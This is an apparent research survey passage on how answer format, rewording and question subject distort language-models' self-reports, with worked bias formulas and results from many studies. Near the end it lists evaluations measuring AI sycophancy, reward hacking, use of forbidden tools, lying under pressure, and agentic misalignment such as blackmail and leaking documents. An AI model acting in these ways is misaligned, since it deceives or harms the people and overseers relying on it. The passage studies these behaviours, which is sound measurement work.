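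In their own version, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score from 0 to 100, computed from its activations. It was told to maximize the score but not what the score measured. In some sessions the score rewarded activations typical of positive sentiment, in others it rewarded the opposite, and in a third group it was random. Someone reading the conversation could not work out the target, but the model could in principle find it by trial and error.

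Of 120 combinations of dataset, model, layer and measure, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, and all the effects were small. The significant differences clustered in one dataset and one model. In the sentiment sessions that Aoki and colleagues plot in detail, the activations drifted toward the positive end under all three kinds of score, including the random one. Without the random and reversed scores for comparison, that drift would have looked like successful control.

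## Option order, answer labels and the words yes and no

Suppose a prompt asks a language model "Do you like taking risks? Answer yes or no", and the model answers "yes". It may have done so because it tends to take risks, but it would also have given this answer if it favored agreeing with questions, the word "yes", or the first option listed. Response-form bias is the general name for a tendency to favor an answer because of its word, label or position, or because it is affirmative.

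Response-form bias can occur even when the topic doesn't suggest an answer. In the formula for a leading question, it is part of b, the general tendency to say yes. Most of the evidence comes from moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and text classification, and only a little from questions about the model itself.

### Asking the question both ways

A simple check is to ask the opposite question as well. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with twenty moral dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 reasoning configurations, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma has two courses of action, one based on weighing harms and benefits and the other on a moral rule. After the story, the model gets a question about the first course, such as "Do you approve", or the same question with "oppose" instead of "approve". A model with a settled view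 should give opposite answers to the two versions.

Let p₊ be how often the model favors the cost-benefit course when "yes" is the answer that favors it, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance z runs from −1 (always for the rule) to +1 (always for the cost-benefit course). The bias b is positive for a model that leans toward yes and negative for one that leans toward no. This b is a difference between observed rates, whereas the b in the earlier formula was a strength inside the sigmoid. The share of yes answers over the whole pair is (1 + b)/2, so a model with b = −0.90 answers yes 5% of the time.

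The same arithmetic works for self-reports. If a model really is risk-seeking and the two questions are replaced with "Do you seek risk?" and "Do you avoid risk?", it answers the first correctly with probability (1 + z + b)/2 and the second with probability (1 + z − b)/2. The average is (1 + z)/2, so b cancels, much as a fixed lean cancelled over two models with opposite dispositions.

### Whether models lean toward yes or no

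People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a bias survey researchers call acquiescence. By one estimate, the effect is around 10%. In 2024 Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine language models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions to see whether they shared this and other human response biases. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the models generally did not. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to other changes. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also examined language models' survey answers that year.

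Only 176 of the questions in the Tjuatja study were about acquiescence, and the yes/no versions used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which make the meaning of "yes" unclear. Braun (2025) ran a larger test with plainer wording in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Five models classified passages from legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version of the question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

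In English, renaming the options to yes and no increased how often models chose the second option, now "no", by between 31% and 203%. Braun also found more "no" answers to the "disagree" question in four of the five models, even though "no" there means that the clause is valid. Braun concluded that models lean toward the word "no" whatever it implies, whereas humans lean toward "yes". The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

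The result for the "disagree" question depends on a doubtful comparison. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of answers for the *second* option in the neutral version, but "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" corresponds to the *first* option. Measured against the first option, "no" became less common in all five models. The published English counts are enough to calculate b for the "agree" and "disagree" questions:

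| Model | Yes to "do you agree" | Yes to "do you disagree" | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

On this measure, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. All five shift toward rejecting the suggested description, whether the question asks them to agree or to disagree. Option order may explain part of this shift, because the neutral version always named the same option first, and a bias toward the first option would have inflated that option's count. So the study shows that a yes/no format changes answers a great deal, but it doesn't establish a general lean toward "no". The direction of the lean probably differs between models, as it did in the logic questions.

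### Separating the word from its position

Prompts usually put "yes" before "no", so b still mixes the pull of the word with the pull of its place. Huang therefore asked each question in both orders. If W is the pull toward the word "yes" and P the pull toward whichever word comes first, then

b with yes first = W + P

b with no first = W − P

The word effect, W, is half the sum of the two contrasts, and the position effect, P, is half their difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the contrasts were −0.91 with yes first and −0.48 with no first, so W is −0.70 and P is −0.21. The negative values mean that the model strongly favors the word "no" and more weakly favors whichever option comes last. With yes first, the usual order, both preferences favor "no", and the model said yes less than 5% of the time. With no first, they partly cancel, and it said yes about 26% of the time.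 Testing only the usual order would overestimate the word effect by about 30%.

Sonnet 4.5 often failed to give a usable yes or no, and only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four questions were complete. The lean is so large that the missing data cast little doubt on its direction, but its exact size is less certain.

A position effect measured in one format may not hold in another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked models about an earlier answer in three formats. Order effects were mostly small, but GPT-5-mini leaned toward the last option by 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions and 12.9 points in a forced choice. When it restated its answer openly, it leaned toward the first option by 15.8 points, so subtracting a position bias estimated from yes/no questions would have made the open answers worse.

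### Attachment to the affirmative verdict

W combines a preference for the word "yes" with a readiness to affirm. Changing the option order can't separate the two, because "yes" is always the affirmative answer in a yes/no question. Huang separated them by having models answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. With two verbs, two ways of assigning the letters and two orders, each question has eight versions.

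Code each answer as Y = +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negative. The design then gives four averages over the eight versions:

- verdict attachment = average of Y
- stance = average of V·Y, where V is +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose"
- label pull = average of L·Y, where L is +1 when A stands for yes and −1 when B does
- position pull = average of O·Y, where O is +1 when the affirmative option comes first and −1 when it comes second

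The letters don't affect the average of Y, because a model that always picks A answers affirmatively in four versions and negatively in the other four. The same is true of a model that always picks the first option or always favors the same course of action. The table compares Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.6-Luna, both without reasoning.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no format: b with yes first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
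| Yes/no format: word and verdict together | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Yes/no format: position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Letter format: verdict attachment | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Letter format: pull toward A | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Letter format: position | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Luna says yes to 46% of the questions in the usual yes/no format, so an audit that only reversed the question would find almost nothing wrong with it. When letters replace yes and no, it gives the affirmative answer 71% of the time. The result was similar with the numerals 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite pattern, with a very large bias in the yes/no format and almost no verdict attachment, though its letter results cover only 11 of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison.

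It isn't clear why Luna's pull toward the affirmative disappears in the yes/no format. If the effects simply added up, the words "yes" and "no" would have to pull Luna toward "no" by about 0.45 to cancel it. Another of Huang's tests makes this less plausible, because word-like labels pulled Luna away from the negative label, unlike the Claude models, which were pulled toward it.

The attachment also depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. In a follow-up, Huang used two complete questions about complementary actions instead of changing the verb. Yes to one favored the cost-benefit course, and yes to the other favored the rule. With letters, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and its interval now included zero. In the yes/no format, the combined pull of word and verdict moved toward no, from −0.03 to −0.29.

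One reason may be that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. A respondent torn over a dilemma could approve of an action in one respect and oppose it in another, and so say yes to both questions without being biased toward yes. Questions about dispositions have the same problem. Someone can enjoy risk and still avoid it, so answering yes to both "Do you enjoy risk?" and "Do you avoid risk?" need not indicate a bias.

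### Close calls

A model's stance z on a question limits how much bias b it can show there. Because p₊ and p₋ are both between 0 and 1, |b| is at most 1 − |z|. If the stance is 0.9, the measured bias can be at most 0.1 in size, however strong the model's underlying bias is.

To measure the pull itself, Huang needed an estimate of each model's stance that didn't come from yes/no answers. Models rated how acceptable each course of action was on 24 versions of a numerical scale, with different wordings and directions, and the average difference between the two courses gave a stance θ from −1 to +1. A curve then linked θ to the yes/no answers:

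p₊ = sigmoid((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = sigmoid((θ − m)/s)

Here m is the pull, in the same units as the stance, and s measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. When s is small, the model is decisive, and its answers switch abruptly from one side to the other. The values below are illustrative and use m = −0.4, a pull toward no.

| Stance θ | b for a gradual model (s = 0.4) | b for a decisive model (s = 0.1) |
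|---|---|---|
| 0 (torn) | −0.46 | −0.96 |
| 0.4 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| 0.8 (clear view) | −0.22 | −0.02 |

Both models have the same underlying bias, but the decisive one appears almost completely biased on dilemmas where it has no clear preference and almost unbiased where it does. Whether it passes an audit therefore depends on which questions the auditor picks.

A bias near zero can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was torn on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a pull could easily have shown up, yet the estimate of m was only −0.03. A modest pull is still possible, since the interval ran from −0.12 to +0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was torn on only three dilemmas, and its small average bias hid a pull toward "no" and an opposing pull toward the first option.

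The curve was partly successful at predicting new answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Huang used the fitted values to predict the average bias on ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual effect was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position the old average would have been a better guess than the curve. A fixed pull filtered by stance seems roughly right for averages, but it is little help in predicting how far wording will move any one answer.

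### Reasoning and free text

Letting a model reason before it answers often reduces the bias, but not every part of it. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's yes-first contrast moved toward zero by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but barely changed the word pull. Luna's contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of reasoning, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. An ordinary audit would have missed that improvement. GPT-5.4-mini's contrast grew from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

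Requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will produce any. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls, and Luna produced none in 60.5%. Researchers who compare settings have to check how much reasoning the models produced.

Huang proposes the more direct remedy of not asking for a coded answer. The model states in its own words the one course of action it would take, and two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, serve as judges and classify the statement separately. Of 23,035 statements, 97.5% took a side in the view of both judges. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored, and disagreed only about whether the model had taken a side. Swapping the order in which the judges saw the options reversed no verdicts.

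Stances from free text also correlated with the numerical ratings, at a median of 0.87 across the 21 configurations that had both. The correlation with the yes/no answers was equally strong once Huang had averaged those over both versions of the question and both orders. Two methods can rank the dilemmas alike and still place a model at different points on the scale. Still, three quite different formats gave similar rankings, which would be hard to explain if the answers depended only on the format.

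Asking for free text removes the answer words and labels, but a question that lists alternatives can still produce an order effect. GPT-5-mini, for example, leaned toward the first option when it restated its answer in free text. For self-reports, even a good transcription establishes only what the model claimed, and the claim may be false.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* uses a related method for self-reports about missing images or text. The model has to predict the effect of restoring an input by naming the answer it would then give, instead of saying yes or no. A named answer is much more specific, so it is harder to get right by luck than "Yes, it would change", which could be right half the time by chance in a balanced test.

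### Questions about the model itself

The closest thing to a crossed design on self-descriptions comes from personality questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire in which roughly half the items for each trait point the other way. Agreement with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, for example, and agreement with "I keep my cool" counts against it. For each trait they calculated

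trait = midpoint + ½·(mean rating on forward items − mean rating on reversed items)

bias = ½·(mean rating on forward items + mean rating on reversed items) − midpoint

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to every item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. It would score as anxious on a questionnaire with only forward items and as calm on one with only reversed items. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item.

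If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high average ratings on the forward items should have low average ratings on the reversed ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was −0.82 among 20,993 people but +0.68 among the models, so models that rated one kind of item high tended to rate the other high too. Meyer and colleagues use (1 + ρ)/2 to convert a correlation ρ into the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias. For neuroticism, that share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

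The 81–90% is bias's share of two sources of difference between models, not its share of what a model says about itself. It would be high even with a modest bias if developers had trained all the models toward much the same personality. But the bias was often large in absolute terms too. Even the ten proprietary models, which did better than the 46 open-weight ones, had about twice the typical human bias on openness and extraversion, though their bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness. A questionnaire with few reversed items would mostly rank models by how they use the scale.

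The questionnaire separates the trait from the pull toward one end of the scale, but it can't show whether that pull is toward larger numbers, a place in the list or agreement, because a high rating combines all three. The pattern persisted when Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale for every item. They suggest reversing it for only half the items, which could separate the pull from the trait without rewriting the items, but they haven't tried it.

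Response-form bias can also affect the behaviour that researchers use to check a self-report. In a choice between lotteries, a model that always picks option B will seem to like risk if B is always the riskier lottery. If B is also the risk-seeking answer to the self-report question, the report will match the behaviour even though neither reflects a disposition toward risk. Meyer and colleagues found the lottery-type tasks at least as vulnerable to this bias as the questionnaires. They also found that a model's bias was less consistent between questionnaires and tasks than within either, so a false match is possible but not inevitable.

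Some newer studies of self-reports include part of this protection. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses 240 items about typical assistant behaviour, such as matching the length of a reply to the question, and reverses about half of them. The items also don't ask a model to admit a fault, because models uniformly disagreed with any item containing a word like "unnecessarily". Reversing items would not have solved that problem, because it comes from what the item implies about the model.

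In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update to them should improve, covering all 496 pairs of 32 qualities in both orders. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, swapping the options reversed the result in nearly half of the pairs where the model made a clear choice. Yazan counted these pairs as ties, so they could not produce a false winner. But the first option was always labeled A, so the results don't show whether the models were following the letter or the position.

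Averaging over both orders gives a model that always picks the first option a 50% preference for everything, which looks the same as real indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), a study of forced choices about values, calls such a model position-locked and leaves DeepSeek out of one comparison for this reason. Reporting how often the answer changes with the order, as Yazan does, distinguishes the two cases much better than the average alone.

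Reversing the question matters most when a self-report consists of repeated denials. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked eight open-weight models whether it was true that they had subjective experiences, and whether it was true that they did *not*, along with many similar pairs. A model that leans toward "no", as Sonnet 4.5 does, would tend to answer "no" to both. A model that consistently denies being sentient has to answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, and they report that the models consistently deny being sentient. The models also attributed consciousness to humans in questions with the same form, so a general habit of saying "no" can't explain the denials. However, the instructions always named "Yes" before "No", so the results can't separate an effect of the word from an effect of its position.

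No study seems to have run Huang's full crossing on questions about the model itself. The arithmetic still applies because it doesn't depend on the question's topic, and so does the warning that a single yes/no format can't separate a model's report from the effect of the question's form. But there is little reason to expect effects of the same size, such as +0.42 or Sonnet 4.5's −0.70, on a question about risk-taking or feelings, since Luna's verdict attachment fell by more than two thirds when the same dilemmas were presented differently.

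If answer format affects self-reports mainly in close calls, as it does elsewhere, it should matter most for mild dispositions and least for extreme ones. A model that almost always gives in to pushback might report this correctly in any format, while one that gives in half the time might say yes or no depending on which word came last. Testing this would take eight prompts per question and models whose dispositions range from weak to strong.

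## Rewording the question: what a stable answer shows

A paraphrase ablation rewords the question itself, rather than reordering the options or renaming the answers. Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you like taking risks?" and no to "Are you someone who enjoys taking chances?" The wording may have changed the answer, but the model may also have answered differently by chance, or the two questions may not mean quite the same thing. The test is useful only if the experimenter can rule out chance and a difference in meaning.

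### Building the test

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested language models on questions from the World Values Survey, using between 6 and 20 versions of each question. For example, "How important is family in your life?" became "How much does family matter in your life?" The study pooled the answers to all versions into one distribution, which reduces the influence of any single wording but also hides how much the answers differ between versions. Some of the differences came from changes that can't affect the meaning, such as capitalizing "God" or spelling "organisation" with a z.

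Larger changes need a check that the meaning survived. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into scenarios in which a user asks for advice. Three people judged whether one course of action in each scenario supported the statement and the other opposed it. A single objection was enough to remove a scenario, and 8% were removed. That figure could be low because the raters weren't paying attention, so the researchers also paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements. The raters rejected 87% of these, and the rest happened to fit their new statements. A paraphrase study could test its raters the same way by mixing in a few rewordings that deliberately change the meaning.

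Chance matters because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an experimenter asks each version n times, and the scores for any one version have a standard deviation of s. Even if the wording has no effect, the difference between two versions' averages will have a standard deviation of

s·√(2/n)

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two versions' mean scores is 1.6 points with 20 runs per version. With one run per version it is 7.1 points, so a 5-point difference would be little evidence that the wording affected the answer.

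Studies that compare models need a similar baseline for correlations. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) used three parallel wordings of a questionnaire about inner life and repeated some items word for word. The exact repeats correlated at only 0.57 to 0.82, so a correlation of 0.6 between two different wordings might be about as high as the correlation between repeats of the same wording.

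### Adding text to an unchanged question

Answers can shift by far more than sampling noise even when nobody rewords the question. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave four models a 42-item wellbeing scale with statements about things like autonomy and purpose in life. They tested whether the answers stayed stable across prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. Only the text around the statements changed. Three versions asked for odd formatting: a code block, a random mathematical symbol after every sentence, or a flower emoji after every word. Another first had the model rate a fictional conversation between two anxious friends for publication in a newspaper. The last told the model to assume it disliked cats.

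Total scores can range from 42 to 294, and higher scores mean greater wellbeing. The table gives the average over about 20 runs without any addition, the standard deviation between those runs, and the change under each addition.

| | Hermes 3.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, nothing added | 160.7 | 177.7 | 210.0 | 170.3 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 9.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
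| Code block | +4.5 | +26.4 | +2.6 | +20.3 |
| Mathematical symbols | +12.7 | +16.5 | −15.6 | +1.9 |
| Flower emoji | +22.2 | +21.4 | mostly refused | +4.7 |
| Anxious conversation | +6.6 | +21.1 | +43.1 | +31.9 |
| Dislike of cats | −6.0 | +17.8 | +25.7 | +27.7 |

Asking Opus 4 for a code block changed its average by 26.4 points, while noise alone would produce a difference of about 1.5 points. All but three of the changes in the table were statistically significant (the exceptions were the code block for Hermes and Sonnet 3.7, and symbols for Sonnet 4). Half the items are reverse-scored, so a simple pull toward one end of the scale can't explain the changes.

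These shifts look very large next to the run-to-run noise mainly because the noise is so small. Opus 4's 26-point shift over 42 items averages about 0.6 of a point per item on a seven-point scale. The order of the models was also steadier than their scores. Sonnet 3.7 had the highest average in every condition it completed, though with mathematical symbols it led Opus 4 by only 0.3 points. Four models are too few for strong evidence, but this result fits the earlier distinction between getting the level of the scores wrong and getting the ranking wrong.

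The shifts count against the reports only if the additions were neutral. A conversation about self-doubt might reasonably affect how someone answers questions about wellbeing, and the instruction about cats is a request to play a part. The code block is the fairest test, and it had a large effect on two models and little effect on the others.

Tagliabue and Dung also noticed that the answers within each condition were consistent with each other, although the model received every statement in a separate call. They suggest that this consistency may require a stable internal reference point. But all 42 calls in a condition contained the same added text, which could also have made the answers consistent by influencing them all in a similar way.

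An earlier stage of their experiment did involve rewording. They asked three Claude models 100 times what they would most like to talk about or work on "if you could select anything", and another 100 times "if given complete freedom". Among the keywords extracted from Sonnet 4's replies, "consciousness" appeared 80 times under the first wording and 79 under the second. In Sonnet 3.7's replies, "AI" fell from 78 to 39.

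The models then explored a virtual building where one of four rooms held messages about their favourite topics. When reading was free, Sonnet 4 took 55% of its messages from that room and Opus 4 took 42%. Sonnet 3.7 took 26%, about what random choice would give. Sonnet 3.7's top answer had also changed most between the two wordings, so the least stable answer went with the weakest preference in behaviour. This fits the idea that a stable answer is some evidence of a preference, but three models are too few to establish it.

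### Rewordings that ask something else

A third prompt in that experiment invited the models to talk about anything they liked, and "consciousness" appeared only 25 times in Sonnet 4's replies. The low count is weak evidence of inconsistency, because a topic someone is happy to bring up isn't necessarily their favourite.

A similar change of meaning explains much of the result in *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small study on a personal website. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty estimation problems, each with a misleading figure in the prompt. One prompt included the sentence "Some sources estimate the population of Senegal at 54 million", when the true figure is about 18 million. The models had to give an estimate and list anything in the prompt that *could* bias it. They listed the misleading figure in 100% of replies when the list came first and 99.4% when the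 estimate came first. When they had to list only things that had *actually changed* the estimate, these rates fell to 8.9% and 5.0%.

Both sets of answers can be true. A misleading figure could have biased an estimate even if it didn't. In 52 of the 60 combinations of problem and model, it didn't move the typical estimate by the study's threshold of 15%. An accurate respondent would therefore often answer yes to the first question and no to the second. An experimenter who treated the questions as paraphrases would wrongly count this as a failure.

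The drop of about 91 percentage points overstates the effect of the wording, because the scoring rule changed too. For the second instruction, a reply counted only if the model claimed that the figure had changed its estimate. Under the original rule, 42% to 79% of a sample of those replies would have counted, depending on the group. The new instruction changed what the models wrote, but the stricter scoring produced a large part of the drop.

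The answers about actual influence are somewhat informative. When an estimate had moved at least 15% toward the misleading figure, the model reported the influence in 10 of 24 replies, compared with 15 of 336 otherwise. But the misleading figure had a clear effect in only eight combinations of problem and model, and in seven of these the model's typical answer was the misleading figure. When the list came after the estimate, the model could have noticed the match by comparing two numbers on the page.

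Questions about dispositions can change in the same way. "Could a user talk you out of a correct answer?" and "Do users talk you out of correct answers?" share most of their words, but a model that gives in once in a hundred conversations should answer them differently.

Replacing a statement with a scenario is a larger change. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras measured twelve tendencies in two ways. Models rated statements about their typical behaviour, and they also chose which of four responses they would be most likely to give in short scenarios. If both methods measured the same tendencies, they should have ranked the models in a similar order. The rankings were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067.

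Contreras notes that the study included no controlled paraphrase test, so this result should not be attributed to rewording. The scenarios differed from the statements in content, answer format and number, with five scenarios for every twenty statements. Fewer items usually make a noisier measure, which pulls correlations toward zero. Some scenarios may also have failed to measure the tendency they were written for.

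Taubenfeld and colleagues had ruled out most such mismatches by having people check their scenarios, and they still found that self-reports predicted the models' advice poorly. The self-reports often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others. All 25 models tested also put themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This second finding is weaker evidence, because the share of impulsive recommendations depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive option.

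### Cues that survive rewording

The formula for a leading question shows which part of a cue rewording can detect. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the leans of the different versions and w̄ their average. The quantity inside the sigmoid for version k is then

b + d·x + c·w̄ + c·(wₖ − w̄)

Only the last term differs between versions, so a paraphrase test can detect only that term. The average lean, c·w̄, and the general readiness to say yes, b, affect every answer. The table gives the chance that a risk-seeking model correctly says yes, using illustrative values with b = 0.

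| | Three versions that all lean to yes | One leans to yes, one is neutral, one leans to no |
|---|---|---|
| No self-knowledge, strong pull (d = 0, c = 1.5) | 82%, 82%, 82% | 82%, 50%, 18% |
| Self-knowledge, no pull (d = 1.5, c = 0) | 82%, 82%, 82% | 82%, 82%, 82% |
| Some self-knowledge, strong pull (d = 1, c = 1.5) | 92%, 92%, 92% | 92%, 73%, 38% |

If every version of the question suggests the answer yes, the model with no self-knowledge gives the same answers as the one with good self-knowledge. This could easily happen if the paraphrases are written by a language model, which may preserve the suggestion along with the meaning.

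Unstable answers don't prove that self-knowledge is absent. The answers of the model in the bottom row vary widely, but they average 68% yes over the balanced versions. A risk-averse model with the same d and c would average 32%, whereas two models without self-knowledge would both average 50%. Averaging over balanced rewordings can therefore recover information that any single wording obscures. Huang used much the same idea when averaging over 24 versions of a rating scale.

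A difference between two versions also doesn't show which of them is biased. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the official wording of a 62-item political questionnaire with a paraphrase. For four models, the paraphrase moved the economic score in English by 0.9 to 2.5 points, always in the same direction. This consistent shift suggests that at least one version is biased, but the official wording isn't neutral just because it came first. The choice of wording also affected the study's main comparison. Four of five models showed a robust difference between Spanish and English on the economic scale under the paraphrase, but only Mistral Large did under the official wording.

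Which cues a paraphrase test exposes depends on what the rewordings change:

| Cue | Does rewording the question expose it? |
|---|---|
| A loaded word or leading phrase | Yes, if some versions leave it out |
| Spelling, capitals and punctuation | Yes, if they vary |
| A pull toward "yes", a label or a position | No, unless the answer format changes too |
| Suggestive text before the question | No, if it stays in every prompt |
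| The topic | No, because a faithful paraphrase keeps it |
| A common belief about AI assistants | No |

The last two rows follow from preserving the question's meaning. A model that reports being cautious because people generally describe AI assistants that way can give the same generic answer however the question is worded. Contreras similarly suspects that training gives models a coherent way of presenting themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. For example, all 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on a five-point scale.

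### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong. Stability under rewording is a form of reliability. Tagliabue and Dung accordingly treat robustness as necessary but not sufficient for believing a report about wellbeing.

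Contreras measured both properties in the same models. Each model rated each statement 30 times, in separate conversations with the same wording. Contreras grouped the statements into five broader traits, and on all five the scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher. Contreras then checked the self-reports against behaviour by having 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The correlation between self-reports and these ratings, averaged over the five traits, was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

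The ratings were themselves noisy, which limits how high the correlation could have gone:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of reports × reliability of ratings)

For guardedness, a tendency to refuse or be cautious, reliability was 0.975 for the self-reports and 0.62 for people's ratings, so accurate self-reports could have correlated with the ratings at about 0.78. The actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but its interval included zero. The ratings covered replies to only 20 prompts, so results might differ in other situations. But noise in the self-reports can't explain why they disagreed with the ratings, because there was hardly any.

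A questionnaire can even create the behaviour that seems to confirm it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in eleven models on four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The researchers asked about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully, rather than about broad personality traits. They varied the sampling settings, the system prompt and the policy described in the questionnaire, which gave about 54 conditions per model and task. They then calculated how closely reports and behaviour correlated within each model.

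The task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation in one version and in a new conversation in the other. The last two columns show how well the reports and the behaviour, respectively, matched between the two versions.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Reports across versions | Behaviour across versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
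| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' reports stayed fairly consistent, but their link to behaviour disappeared once the models could no longer see the questionnaire, because the behaviour had changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that models tend to adopt a policy when a questionnaire asks them to evaluate it. If so, the questionnaire's wording affects both the report and the behaviour used to check it, and the two can agree even if the model has no lasting disposition.

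The link between self-reports and behavior remained mostly intact for honesty, although the researchers call this finding provisional. For implicit bias, the link was stable but negative, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias accompanying more stereotyped responses. Across the pooled tasks, only two of the eleven models kept a significantly positive link in separate conversations.

These correlations come from varying conditions within one model, so they don't test whether more sycophantic models report more sycophancy. They do show that an experimenter who wants to predict later behaviour should measure it in a fresh conversation.

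Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to make the reports more stable by giving each model a series of detailed characters to play. The reports became more consistent across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but none of the nine models that lacked a positive link between report and behaviour gained one.

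## Asking about "you" and asking about AI assistants in general

Changing whom a question is about can reveal whether a model answered from general knowledge about AI assistants, which rewording the question can't do. In a generic-subject control, the experimenter replaces "you" with a phrase like "a capable AI assistant", keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and compares both sets of answers with the same model's measured behaviour. If the model knows something particular to itself, its answers about itself should fit its behaviour better. If both sets fit equally well, general knowledge is enough to explain the accuracy.

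Blandfort and Pawar built their study around a comparison between asking a model about "you" and asking it about AI assistants in general. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison in 1977 between people's accounts of their own behaviour and the guesses of outside observers.

### Nine evaluations and a frozen test

Each evaluation consists of a set of conditions, and in each condition the researchers measured how often a model did a particular thing.

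| Evaluation | What the rate measures | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer after pushback | 23 |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Gap between demographic groups in favourable decisions, such as loans | 33 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 |
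| MASK | Asserting something the model disbelieves, under pressure | 9 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Making a booking change that an airline's rules forbid | 7 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Handing the airline's customer over to a human | 7 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking documents or letting someone die | 24 |

The model then predicted each rate, typically by estimating in how many of 100 such situations it would take the action. For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. When a model predicted the same rate for every condition, the correlation was undefined, and they scored it as zero.

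To estimate the best correlation that the noise in the measured rates allowed, they simulated pairs of repeat measurements from each observed rate and its number of samples:

noise ceiling = √(correlation between repeats)

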